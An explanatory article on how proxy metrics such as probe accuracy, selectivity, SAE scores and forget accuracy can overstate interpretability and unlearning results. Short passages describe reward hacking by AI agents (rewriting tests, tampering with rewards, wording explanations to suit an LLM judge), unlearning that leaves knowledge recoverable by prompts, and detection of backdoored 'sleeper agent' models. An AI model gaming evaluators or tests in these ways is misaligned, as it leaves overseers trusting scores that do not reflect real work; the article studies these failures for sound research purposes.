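# Proxy metrics that made interpretability and unlearning methods look better than they were

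## What a proxy metric is, and what interpretability and unlearning try to achieve

Interpretability is the study of what information a trained neural network holds, in what form, and which internal steps lead to its output. Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge, such as private records or instructions for making a weapon, without training a new model from scratch. Researchers can't directly measure how well people understand a model or how completely a piece of knowledge has been removed, so they report something they can compute, such as the accuracy of a small classifier or the share of test questions the model gets wrong after unlearning.

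A proxy metric is a quantity that researchers measure in place of the thing they care about, called the target, because the target is hard to measure. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write the target as a goal *G(s)* and the proxy as a metric *M(s)*, both functions of a system's state *s*. The person in charge cannot observe *G*, and so accepts any state for which *M(s)* reaches some threshold *c*. In interpretability, *s* might be one version of a tool, *M* its benchmark score, and *c* the score of the best earlier version. *G* would be how accurately the tool describes the model, which is unknown for real language models.

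### Layers and activations

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to what it received. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, give the rule for layer ℓ in a form that amounts to this:

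*h*(ℓ) = *h*(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

The attention update brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) update transforms each token's vector separately. The intermediate vectors that a network computes are called its activations. In Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google that many of these studies use, the vector that passes from layer to layer has 2,304 numbers for each token.

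Researchers with a copy of the model can record every activation exactly, and can overwrite any of them to see what changes. But they have no direct way to tell what the activations mean. A single unit of the network often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, so examining the activations one at a time explains little.

### Four research programs and the numbers they report

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from a model's activations. They use probes to find out what information about a text the model represents, at which layer, and, in stronger claims, what information it uses. The proxy metric is the probe's accuracy on examples it did not see in training. High accuracy shows that a classifier can extract the property, but not that any later layer uses it. A flexible probe may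 also have partly learned the task by itself, a problem that researchers address with a corrected score called selectivity.

Probing needs a researcher who already knows which property to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to find properties without that knowledge. They rest on the hypothesis that a model represents many properties, called features, as directions in the space of activations, and that only a few features are present in any one input. An SAE is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary; one widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2b has about 65,000 directions. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has its own direction and pattern of firing, and is meant to capture a feature. The goal is to find the features the model really has, but nobody knows what those are for a real language model, as Chanin (2026) points out in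 *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. Researchers instead report how closely the sum matches the original activations (explained variance) and how many latents it uses on average (L0), both of which SAEs are trained to do well on. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE with very low error may still rebuild the activations differently from how the model computed them.

Nobody can study 65,000 latents by hand, so researchers automate the explanations. A language model reads passages on which a latent fires and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second language model then sees only the description and predicts whether the latent will fire on new passages. The explanation score measures how good those predictions are. The goal is a correct account of what the latent represents and what part it plays in the model's computation. A description can predict firing well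 without explaining the latent's part in the computation, since the model may not use the latent at all.

In unlearning, a developer specifies a forget set of material the model should lose and a retain set of material it should keep. An algorithm then alters the model, usually by further training. The goal is to remove the forget-set knowledge from the network so that it can't be recovered. Researchers usually measure forget accuracy, the altered model's accuracy on questions about the forget set, and treat lower as better as long as accuracy on the retain set holds up. But a model can fail these questions while still containing the knowledge. Barez and colleagues note that with a related family of methods, which erase single concepts, certain prompts may still elicit the supposedly lost capability, without any sign that the erasure failed.

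### Null baselines and simple baselines

We learn little from a score unless we know what it would have been if the claim were false. A null baseline is a comparison case in which the claimed effect cannot be present, such as an untrained model or random labels. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis at the time, which ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures.

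*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, after replacing its weights with random ones. The experimenters fed it 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged the activations for each sentence, and trained a simple probe to tell favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. The probe did better than chance even though the network had learned nothing. One plausible reason is that a random network's activations still carry traces of the input words, which alone reveal a good deal about whether a review is favorable. Most people would compare a probe with chance, but that baseline is too low. Some published effects that are large compared with chance are unremarkable compared with what a random network produces.

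The choice of null baseline depends on the claim. Random weights test whether training made any difference, while shuffled labels test whether the analysis would find a pattern even where there is none. Neither test takes much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* estimates that several such checks require at most one pass through the model. Twenty random draws are enough to reach the customary 5 percent significance level, since the smallest possible p-value is then 1/21.

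A simple baseline is the established method that does the same task with the least effort, and a new method must show an advantage over it. For an SAE, Barez and colleagues suggest baselines including the principal components of the activations (the directions along which they vary most), individual neurons and, where labels exist, supervised probes. Comparing against a simple baseline helps show whether the new method is worth the extra effort, while a null baseline helps show whether there is an effect at all. A method can pass one comparison and fail the other. For example, an SAE might find structure in a trained model that it never finds in a random one, and still be worse at flagging harmful prompts than a classifier that takes a minute to train.

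### How a proxy metric fails

A proxy metric can be high even when the target is absent. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights. In many settings, the explanation and reconstruction scores were close to those for properly trained models. The scores depended less on the target than people had assumed, and they were high without anyone gaming them or trying hard to raise them. A null baseline is the way to detect this problem.

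A proxy metric may also be too noisy to rank methods, even if it tracks the target on average. Chanin trained four close variants of one SAE design, each from three random starting points. On several standard metrics, a different variant won for each starting point. Progress in this field comes largely from small comparisons like this, and later work builds on whichever variant won. If a variant wins by chance, researchers spend their effort on changes that only look like improvements and overlook some real ones. Researchers can guard against this by repeating runs, but not by adding a null baseline.

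Finally, a metric that tracked the target well when researchers introduced it may stop doing so once people optimize it. Its early success contributes to this, because people try to raise their scores on metrics they trust.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

This last failure is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, he observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms that can cause such a collapse.

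Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than an imperfect metric. Suppose that *M* = *G* + error, where the error is random noise. Selecting for a high *M* then selects for high quality and also for lucky errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected true advantage of a method is its measured advantage multiplied by

variance of *G* / (variance of *G* + variance of error)

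If the true differences and the noise have equal variances, a measured lead of two points corresponds to an expected true lead of one. Among close variants, the true differences might have a third of the noise's standard deviation, and the expected true lead is then a tenth of the measured one, or 0.2 points. An SAE that tops a table of twenty similar designs is therefore probably good, but luck almost certainly raised its score. It is still the best bet of the twenty, so the harm lies mostly in overestimating it.

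That reassurance depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes the same sum and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normal. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, enormous errors are much more common than enormous merit, and the metric and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers. A benchmark with a flaw that occasionally produces a huge score might be closer to the power-law case than to the normal one.

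Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a system outside the range in which anyone has observed the relation between metric and goal. Among ordinary SAEs, lower L0 may well go with more readable latents, but an SAE that can use only two or three latents per token would have to merge or drop properties. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, likens regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation, and considers the extremal variant harder to anticipate because the change in behavior is sharp.

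In causal Goodhart, someone improves the metric by some means other than advancing the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who raises students' grades by changing them directly, without teaching the students anything. Similarly, in unlearning, training a model to pick wrong answers to questions about the forget set lowers forget accuracy, as removing the knowledge would, but leaves the knowledge in the model.

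Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. One form is the cobra effect, named for a story about colonial India in which people bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI research agent (a system that proposes, runs and reports experiments with little human input) could do something similar if it were rewarded for the explanation score, by wording its descriptions to suit the tendencies of the language model that judges them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) left out this variant because the models it studied were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately. Models are no longer too weak to do this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the typical patterns in coding agents. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026)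 calls the evaluator the component most exposed to gaming, because an automated research system optimizes it directly.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a blog post about Garrabrant's earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional variant does not seem to be what the original law was about. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves grant that their categories do not match the original discussion. The second objection is a fair criticism of the name, but the mechanism is real. Noise misleads a researcher who compares two methods once, even with no pressure on the metric, which is a reason to treat noise as a failure in its own right.

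### What follows when a metric misleads

If a metric is misleading, the evidence for a method is weaker than it seemed, but the method may still have value. Heap and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their own results, calling the common SAE metrics "useful but insufficient proxies".

The value of a proxy metric also depends on its use. Probe accuracy is poor evidence that a model relies on a piece of information, but that weakness hardly mattered in a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe. The experiment used "sleeper agents", models with a hidden harmful behavior that a trigger in the prompt, such as a particular year, sets off. The researchers took the average difference in activations between "yes" and "no" answers to a question such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and scored new inputs by how far their activations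 lay along that direction. The score separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 percent of the time. Because the only aim was to detect triggered inputs, the detector's accuracy directly measured success on those inputs, whether or not the model used the direction.

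## Probe accuracy as evidence of linguistic structure

Between about 2016 and 2019, many researchers trained probes on sentences annotated by linguists to test whether neural networks that process language represent grammar. If a probe did well on new sentences, they usually concluded that the network encoded the annotated property.

### How researchers read high accuracy

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. Each was a linear classifier:

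probabilities of the labels = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

Here *h* is a layer's activation vector, *W* and *b* are the numbers the probe learns, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Alain and Bengio worked on image classifiers, not language models. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error rate fell from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent at the last block of layers, rarely rising along the way. They described this as measuring how easily a linear classifier can separate the categories at each depth.

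In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) trained translation systems, froze them, and trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict each word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations. They used the classifier's quality "as a proxy to the quality of the extracted representations". The classifier was more accurate on the first layer's activations than on the second's, but adding the second layer improved the translations. They inferred that lower layers learn the structure of words and higher layers focus more on meaning.

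In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) built ten tasks on whole sentences, such as predicting the tense of the main verb. They wrote that if the classifier succeeds at this, the encoder "is storing readable tense information" in its vectors. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) drew a similar inference from weaker evidence. Its classifiers beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label, and it took this to entail that the activations contain nontrivial information about word structure.

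*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019), the broadest survey of the period, tested four models on eight kinds of label, from parts of speech to coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). The models included BERT and ELMo, a 2018 recurrent language model that reads text in both directions. The probe received only the vectors for the phrase being labeled, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come through the model. The models did much better than word vectors that ignore context on syntax, but only a little better on semantics.

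### The inference and its weak premise

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The probe receives only the model's activations.
2. It predicts the property accurately in sentences that it did not see in training.
3. A probe could not do this unless the activations already represented the property.
4. So the activations represent the property, and the model learned to represent it during its own training.

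The experiments establish the first two steps. The third is weak because the probe itself learns from a large amount of training data. The Penn Treebank, the usual English corpus for this work, has about 950,000 labeled words. If the activations encode only which word the model is processing, a flexible probe can memorize each word's usual tag. Testing on new sentences does little to rule this out, because most of their words also appear in the training data.

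In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018), a lookup table that gave every word its most frequent tag, without any neural network, reached 89.9 percent accuracy on parts of speech. A probe that scores 97 percent is far above chance on a set of 45 tags, but it beats the relevant baseline by seven points.

Conneau and colleagues made the problem worse, though for a good reason. They wanted training sets large enough for probes with several layers and many parameters, in case a network stores some properties in a form that no linear classifier can read. Such a probe can detect those properties, but it can also learn structure that the model never had.

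The fourth step needs separate evidence. Even if the activations represent the property, that representation may come from the network's architecture or its input word vectors rather than from what the network learned from text.

### Untrained networks as a null baseline

Zhang and Bowman tested that step by probing an LSTM with random weights. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and carries information forward. They also varied how much labeled data the probe received. The probe predicted parts of speech and supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe how each word combines with its neighbors and so nearly determine the sentence's parse. Accuracies are in percent, and the random-network figures are from the better of two such networks.

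| | Parts of speech, all data | Parts of speech, 1% of data | Supertags, all data | Supertags, 1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag for each word | 89.9 | 81.8 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.8 | 74.5 | 85.4 | 62.0 |
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network came within about three percentage points of the best language model on parts of speech. It also beat some trained networks, including one trained on 63 million sentences to copy its input, which reached 91.8 percent.

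An untrained LSTM can beat the table of frequent tags because it mixes traces of the neighboring words into each vector. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorizing short sequences of words together with their tags, which takes many examples. Two results support this. When they cut the probe's training data to 1 percent, the untrained network scored below the table, while the language model lost only two points. When they trained probes to identify the neighboring words, probes on the untrained network did better than those on any trained network. The trained networks therefore revealed tags better despite preserving less information about neighboring words, which is hard to explain unless they had learned something about syntax.

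This baseline weakened many absolute claims but did not refute the general one. It also produced a puzzling result on one of Conneau and colleagues' tasks, which was to detect sentences in which they had replaced a noun or verb with an odd substitute. An untrained encoder scored 73.3 percent, well above the 50 percent expected by chance, and the same architecture scored 73.2 percent after training on English–French translation. They attributed this to biases in the architecture but left the explanation open.

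Their untrained encoders still received word vectors from a trained model, and Tenney and colleagues also kept ELMo's trained word layer when they randomized everything above it. This baseline shows what training adds beyond good word vectors. Voita and Titov (2020) reran the comparison in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* and found that the answer depends heavily on the task. On parts of speech, accuracy was 91.3 percent with ELMo's word layer, 95.7 with the randomized first layer and 97.8 with the trained one, so the randomized layer achieved about two thirds of the trained layer's gain from context. On labeling phrases (noun phrase, verb phrase and so on), the figures were 75.9, 77.6 and 86.4, and the randomized layer achieved only a sixth of the gain. Part-of-speech tagging was the field's favorite test, but it was among the tasks least able to show what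 a model had learned.

### Control tasks, step by step

Comparison with an untrained network doesn't show how much the probe itself contributes to accuracy on a trained model. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) addressed this by keeping the trained model and randomizing the labels. The procedure for parts of speech has four steps.

1. List every distinct word (word type) in the corpus.
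2. For each type, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, so that the random labels have about the same frequencies as the real ones.
3. Relabel the whole corpus, training and test portions alike, giving each occurrence of a word the tag that its type drew.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these labels.

Take the sentence "the girl saw the saw", and suppose that "the" draws noun, "girl" draws verb and "saw" draws adjective.

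| Word | the | girl | saw | the | saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real label | determiner | noun | verb | determiner | noun |
| Control label | noun | verb | adjective | noun | adjective |

In the real task, the two occurrences of "saw" have different labels, and the probe needs some information about context to tell them apart, whereas in the control task they share a label and context doesn't help. No rule connects "girl" with its control label, verb, so the probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its randomly assigned label. It can only guess the label of a test word that never occurred in training, and the share of such words limits control accuracy.

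Random labels for each *occurrence* would have been a weaker test, since nobody can predict those on new text. Labels fixed for each type reward the kind of memorizing that also raises scores on real tags. Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A selective probe does well on the real task but memorizes poorly, so the structure more plausibly came from the activations.

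### Selectivity on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The comparison included probes on the first layer of ELMo with default settings.

| Probe for parts of speech | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |

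The three probes reached the same accuracy on the real tags, but the ones with hidden layers could also learn an arbitrary label for nearly every word in the vocabulary. They may have memorized the real tags too, so a score of 97.3 percent from one of them is weak evidence of how ELMo organizes words. The linear probe had much less capacity to memorize, though its 71.2 percent accuracy on random labels is still high.

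Selectivity doesn't replace comparison with an untrained network, however, because a probe can be fairly selective and highly accurate on a network that has learned nothing from context. When Hewitt and Liang put an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors, the linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6.

The results were less clear-cut for dependency edges. For each word, the probe must find the word it depends on grammatically. In the example, "girl" depends on the verb "saw". The control task randomly assigns each word type one of three targets: itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. The simplest probe is bilinear, meaning it scores every pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a single learned matrix.

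| Probe for dependency edges | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Hewitt and Liang's text gives a selectivity of 16.7 for the default bilinear probe. Their results table gives 6.6, which matches the difference between the two accuracies, and lists 16.7 for a version with dropout. The simple probe therefore has a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the text suggests.

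The negative value also shows that selectivity is hard to interpret as an absolute number. Finding a word's grammatical parent requires the whole sentence, while the control task requires only the word's identity and a choice among three rules, so a probe can do better on the control task and still have found a good deal of syntax. The probes with hidden layers beat the bilinear probe by three to five points on real edges, and they still did well after Hewitt and Liang tuned them for selectivity. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear function cannot extract some of the syntactic information in ELMo, and they advised using the more flexible probe in such cases.

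### Why dropout did not help

Most researchers knew that probes should not be too powerful, and they usually limited them with dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did little for the probes that most needed it. With 40 percent dropout, selectivity on parts of speech fell from 4.5 to 4.1 for probes with one hidden layer and from 4.2 to 3.4 for those with two. Dropout did help the simplest probes, raising selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7 for the bilinear probe and from 26.0 to 29.8 for the linear one.

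Dropout is a remedy for overfitting, where a classifier does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Memorizing word types is a different problem, because the memorized labels also work on new sentences made of the same words. A probe can therefore score almost as well on test data as on training data and still be relying on a memorized table of words and labels.

Shrinking the probe was more effective. Cutting the one-hidden-layer probe from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its part-of-speech accuracy by only a tenth of a point, to 97.2 percent, while its control accuracy dropped to 80.6 percent. Selectivity therefore rose from 4.5 to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences also worked for parts of speech, as Zhang and Bowman's results would suggest, but it badly hurt accuracy on dependency edges. The right amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, helped too, but that amount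 could not be predicted in advance.

### The reversed ranking of ELMo's layers

Several studies had found that probes predict parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and concluded that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang obtained the same accuracies but found that selectivity was higher for the second layer.

| | First layer: accuracy | First layer: selectivity | Second layer: accuracy | Second layer: selectivity |
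|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 97.2 | 26.0 | 96.6 | 31.4 |
| Parts of speech, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 4.5 | 97.0 | 8.8 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.7 | 6.7 | 84.5 | 6.2 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.5 | −1.0 | 89.5 | 1.4 |

They suggested that the first layer has a small lead in accuracy because it is closer to the input, which makes each word easier to recognize, and probes use this to supplement whatever the layer represents about grammar. The linear probe's control accuracy, calculated by subtracting selectivity from accuracy, is 71.2 percent on the first layer and 65.2 percent on the second, which supports the premise that words are easier to recognize from the first layer.

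Hewitt and Liang call the pattern consistent across all probes, but the bilinear probe is an exception, with 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second. The bilinear probe also loses five points of accuracy between the two layers, which is hard to explain by word recognition alone. The evidence for the reversal is strong for parts of speech. Whether it means that the second layer is better depends on whether a layer should lose credit for making words easy to recognize, and the later debate was largely about this question.

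### The objection from information content

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for weak probes altogether. If the goal is to find out how much information the activations *R* hold about a label *T*, they argued, the natural measure is mutual information:

I(*T*; *R*) = H(*T*) − H(*T* | *R*)

H(*T*) is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, before we see the activations, and H(*T* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Nobody knows the second quantity, but a probe's cross-entropy loss on test data is, on average, at least as high. Subtracting that loss from H(*T*) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether the representation encodes the structure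 or the probe has just learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a false dichotomy, because no probe can learn to predict a label from activations that carry no information about it.

They then turned the same reasoning against probing itself. The data-processing inequality is a theorem according to which no computation on some data can increase the information that the data hold about anything else. Suppose that BERT never assigns the same vector to two different words-in-context, which is very likely, since vectors have so many possible values. Then one could in principle recover the sentence *S* from its activations, and

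I(*T*; *S*) ≥ I(*T*; BERT(*S*)) ≥ I(*T*; *S*)

BERT computes its activations from the sentence, so they cannot contain more information about syntax than the raw text does. They also cannot contain less, because the sentence is recoverable from them. We therefore know before training any probe that the activations and the text contain exactly the same amount of information about syntax.

The proof assumes only that BERT gives different inputs different representations. A network with random weights would normally do that too, so mutual information can't distinguish a model that has learned grammar from one that has learned nothing. Pimentel and colleagues largely agree that this is a reason to look for another measure. They acknowledge that researchers probably mean ease of extraction, or how easily another system can get the information out, and urge them to define it rigorously.

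Alain and Bengio had made a similar point in 2016 by showing a picture of a lion beside the same image file in hexadecimal. The hexadecimal contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person quickly recognize the danger. They knew that deeper layers can't contain more information about an image's category than shallower ones, but that the information becomes easier to use with depth.

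### The critique of random labels

Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the design of control tasks. Fixing one label per word type removes all ambiguity, so "saw" can never be a verb in one place and a noun in another, and the result doesn't resemble a language. The ideal solution has no learned parameters. It looks up the label that a word had in training and guesses the most common label if the word is new. Maximizing selectivity therefore favors probes that are bad at memorizing. But speakers memorize a great deal when they learn words, and Pimentel and colleagues asked why a probe should be penalized for doing the same.

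In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the flexible probe often mislabeled a singular proper noun ending in *-s*, such as "Systems" in a company name, as a plural, while the linear probe seldom did. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the flexible probe was combining separate cues, such as the plural ending and proper-noun status, into a category that ELMo does not represent. Pimentel and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that a researcher who relies on the flexible probe will misjudge the activations less often because it makes fewer errors overall.

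The critique is a good argument against using selectivity to choose probes, since knowing a word's usual tag is a legitimate part of knowing its part of speech. It is a weaker argument against using control tasks as a diagnostic, because they are meant to measure how much a probe can memorize, and an artificial task that requires only memorization is well suited to that.

As an alternative, Pimentel and colleagues estimated how many more bits of information about a label multilingual BERT's activations contain than fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. For each estimate, they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduced it to 0.23 and fastText to 0.39, so the gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 percent of the total. BERT reduced uncertainty more than fastText in only five of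 eleven languages. On dependency labels, which depend more on context, it did so in all eleven, but never by more than about 12 percent.

BERT seemed to hold 0.13 bits less information about Turkish parts of speech than fastText did. That is impossible by the data-processing inequality, because anyone who can recover the word from BERT's activations can look up its fastText vector. The probes had failed to learn this from 38,000 training words. Pimentel and colleagues concede that even the best available probes therefore measured in part how easy the information was to extract.

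### Description length as a measure of effort

Voita and Titov's measure, minimum description length, quantifies that ease. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations for a corpus but only Alice has the labels, and ask for the fewest bits she needs to send them to Bob. She needs fewer bits for the labels if Bob can predict them well. But Bob needs a trained probe to make predictions, and the bits used to get one to him count toward the total.

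With 45 tags and no learning, each label costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, which comes to 5.2 million bits for the Penn Treebank. In the *online code*, Alice sends the first 0.1 percent of the labels at this price. She and Bob then each train the same probe on what they have shared, and she uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on the larger set and continue until Bob has everything:

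length = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(next block of labels | activations)

*K* is the number of possible labels, *t*₁ is the size of the first block, and *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the labels after training on the first *i* blocks. A probe that learns from few examples makes the message short. The *variational code* includes the probe directly in the message length, adding the bits needed to describe its weights to the bits needed to describe the labels given those weights. Weights that don't have to be precise take few bits, and the method also prunes unnecessary units.

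Both codes thus measure what earlier researchers had adjusted by hand. Zhang and Bowman had limited the probe's training data, and Hewitt and Liang had limited its size. Voita and Titov reran Hewitt and Liang's experiment using a probe with two hidden layers and obtained these results with the online code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / control | Code length in kilobits, real / control |
|---|---|---|
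| Word layer | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
| Second layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the word layer, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity would be negative, yet the random labels took nearly twice as many bits to encode. On the first layer, the accuracies differ by less than six points, but the code lengths differ by a factor of five. The variational code gave similar lengths, and the pruned probes show that the extra bits come from the larger network that random labels require. On the first layer, pruning shrank the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real labels, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones.

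Code length was also more stable. Across ten probe designs on the word layer, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while code length was shorter on the real task in all ten. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of the first and second layers (97.48 against 97.31 with one seed, 97.38 against 97.48 with the other), but their code lengths differed clearly with both seeds.

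By this measure, the first layer is better than the second for parts of speech, at 96 kilobits against 115, which agrees with the older accuracy results and contradicts the ranking by selectivity. The second layer has the larger gap between real and random labels because random labels take so many bits to encode there. That gap matters to someone who suspects that the probe is relying on word identity, but not to someone who wants to know how easily a probe can get parts of speech out of a layer.

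Description length still depends on the choice of learner. Alice and Bob must agree in advance on the type of probe, its starting weights and its training procedure, and a very different learner might easily learn other structure. Voita and Titov's ten settings were all perceptrons with one or two hidden layers. But within that range, their measure comes closer than accuracy or selectivity to what Pimentel and colleagues asked for.

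### Control accuracy also depends on the model

Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the probe can learn a control task, which suggests that control accuracy measures the probe alone. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on the language model GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. They used a linear probe, a multilayer perceptron, and a method with no external classifier. For the third method, they trained a series of input vectors, placed before the sentence, that led GPT-2 to produce the label as its next token.

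| Method | Trained GPT-2: real / control | Selectivity | Random GPT-2: real / control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 / 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 / 7.7 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 94.0 / 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 / 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 / 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 / 35.8 |

Control accuracy depended on the network as well as the probe. The perceptron's fell from 69.6 to 45.7 percent on the random GPT-2. A probe can memorize a label for a word only if it can recognize the word, and this was harder with the random network.

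The two null baselines also give different rankings of the methods. Prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three, which would make it the worst. But on the random network it barely beats always guessing the most common tag (12.6 percent), while the other methods still learn a good deal, so by that standard it is the best. Li and colleagues prefer the random-network baseline.

Randomizing a network can make words easier to recognize. In Hewitt and Liang's experiment, the linear probe's control accuracy was about 76 percent on the untrained LSTM and 71 percent on ELMo's trained first layer. The opposite happened with GPT-2, probably because Li and colleagues reset all of GPT-2's weights, including its word vectors, whereas the untrained LSTM received ELMo's trained word vectors.

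Hewitt and Liang's explanation of ELMo's layers already assumes that some layers make memorizing easier than others, but this limits how selectivity can be interpreted. When several probes are trained on the same activations, a difference in control accuracy reflects the probes. Between layers or models, a difference in control accuracy, and therefore a higher selectivity, could come from either the probe's capacity or how easily it can recognize words.

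### Selectivity in later work

Later researchers have used selectivity more as a check on a probe than as a score to maximize, and they have sometimes used the term loosely. Li and colleagues report Hewitt and Liang's original measure, the difference between real and control accuracy, but they also call prompting more selective because it fails on a random network, which is Zhang and Bowman's test. Readers of recent papers therefore need to find out which comparison the term refers to.

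Description length also remains in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) presents this measure, from Voita and Titov, as the solution to the problems with probe accuracy. The paper favors the online code over the variational code because earlier work on image classifiers found that the variational code gives much looser estimates. Voita and Titov found no such gap in their own experiments.

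No single correction has settled which layer of a model represents which property. Li and colleagues probed GPT-2 with a multilayer perceptron and reproduced the well-known ordering in which parts of speech lie in the lowest layers on average, followed by phrases, semantic roles, named entities and coreference. When they used prompting instead, semantic roles were lowest and parts of speech highest. They recommend using several probing methods before claiming where a model stores a property.

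## What probe accuracy leaves open: use by the model, and performance on new data

Researchers have concluded from a single accuracy figure that a property is readable from the activations, that the model uses it to produce its output, and that the probe will work on data unlike its training data. The last conclusion matters to a developer who wants to use a probe to monitor a deployed model for harmful requests or lies. Selectivity and description length refine the claim about readability, but they don't show what the model does with the information or how well the probe will work on a different kind of text.

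### Properties the task does not require

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on data in which the probed property couldn't help with the task. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. They selected the 69,652 sentence pairs in which both main verbs are in the past tense from a standard dataset of 392,702 training pairs. Since tense never varies in these pairs, it can't help a model choose an answer. They trained one set of models on these pairs and another on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses, then froze all the models and trained probes to tell past from present. They also ran the experiment with the grammatical number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

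Probes predicted tense from the activations of a recurrent network, averaged over the sentence, with 82.9 percent accuracy when the network was trained on mixed tenses and 82.8 percent when it was trained only on the past tense (chance is 50 percent). Across four model designs and three properties, probe accuracy never differed by more than three points between the two kinds of training. The probes weren't relying on memorized words, because the words that carry the property differed between the probes' training and test data.

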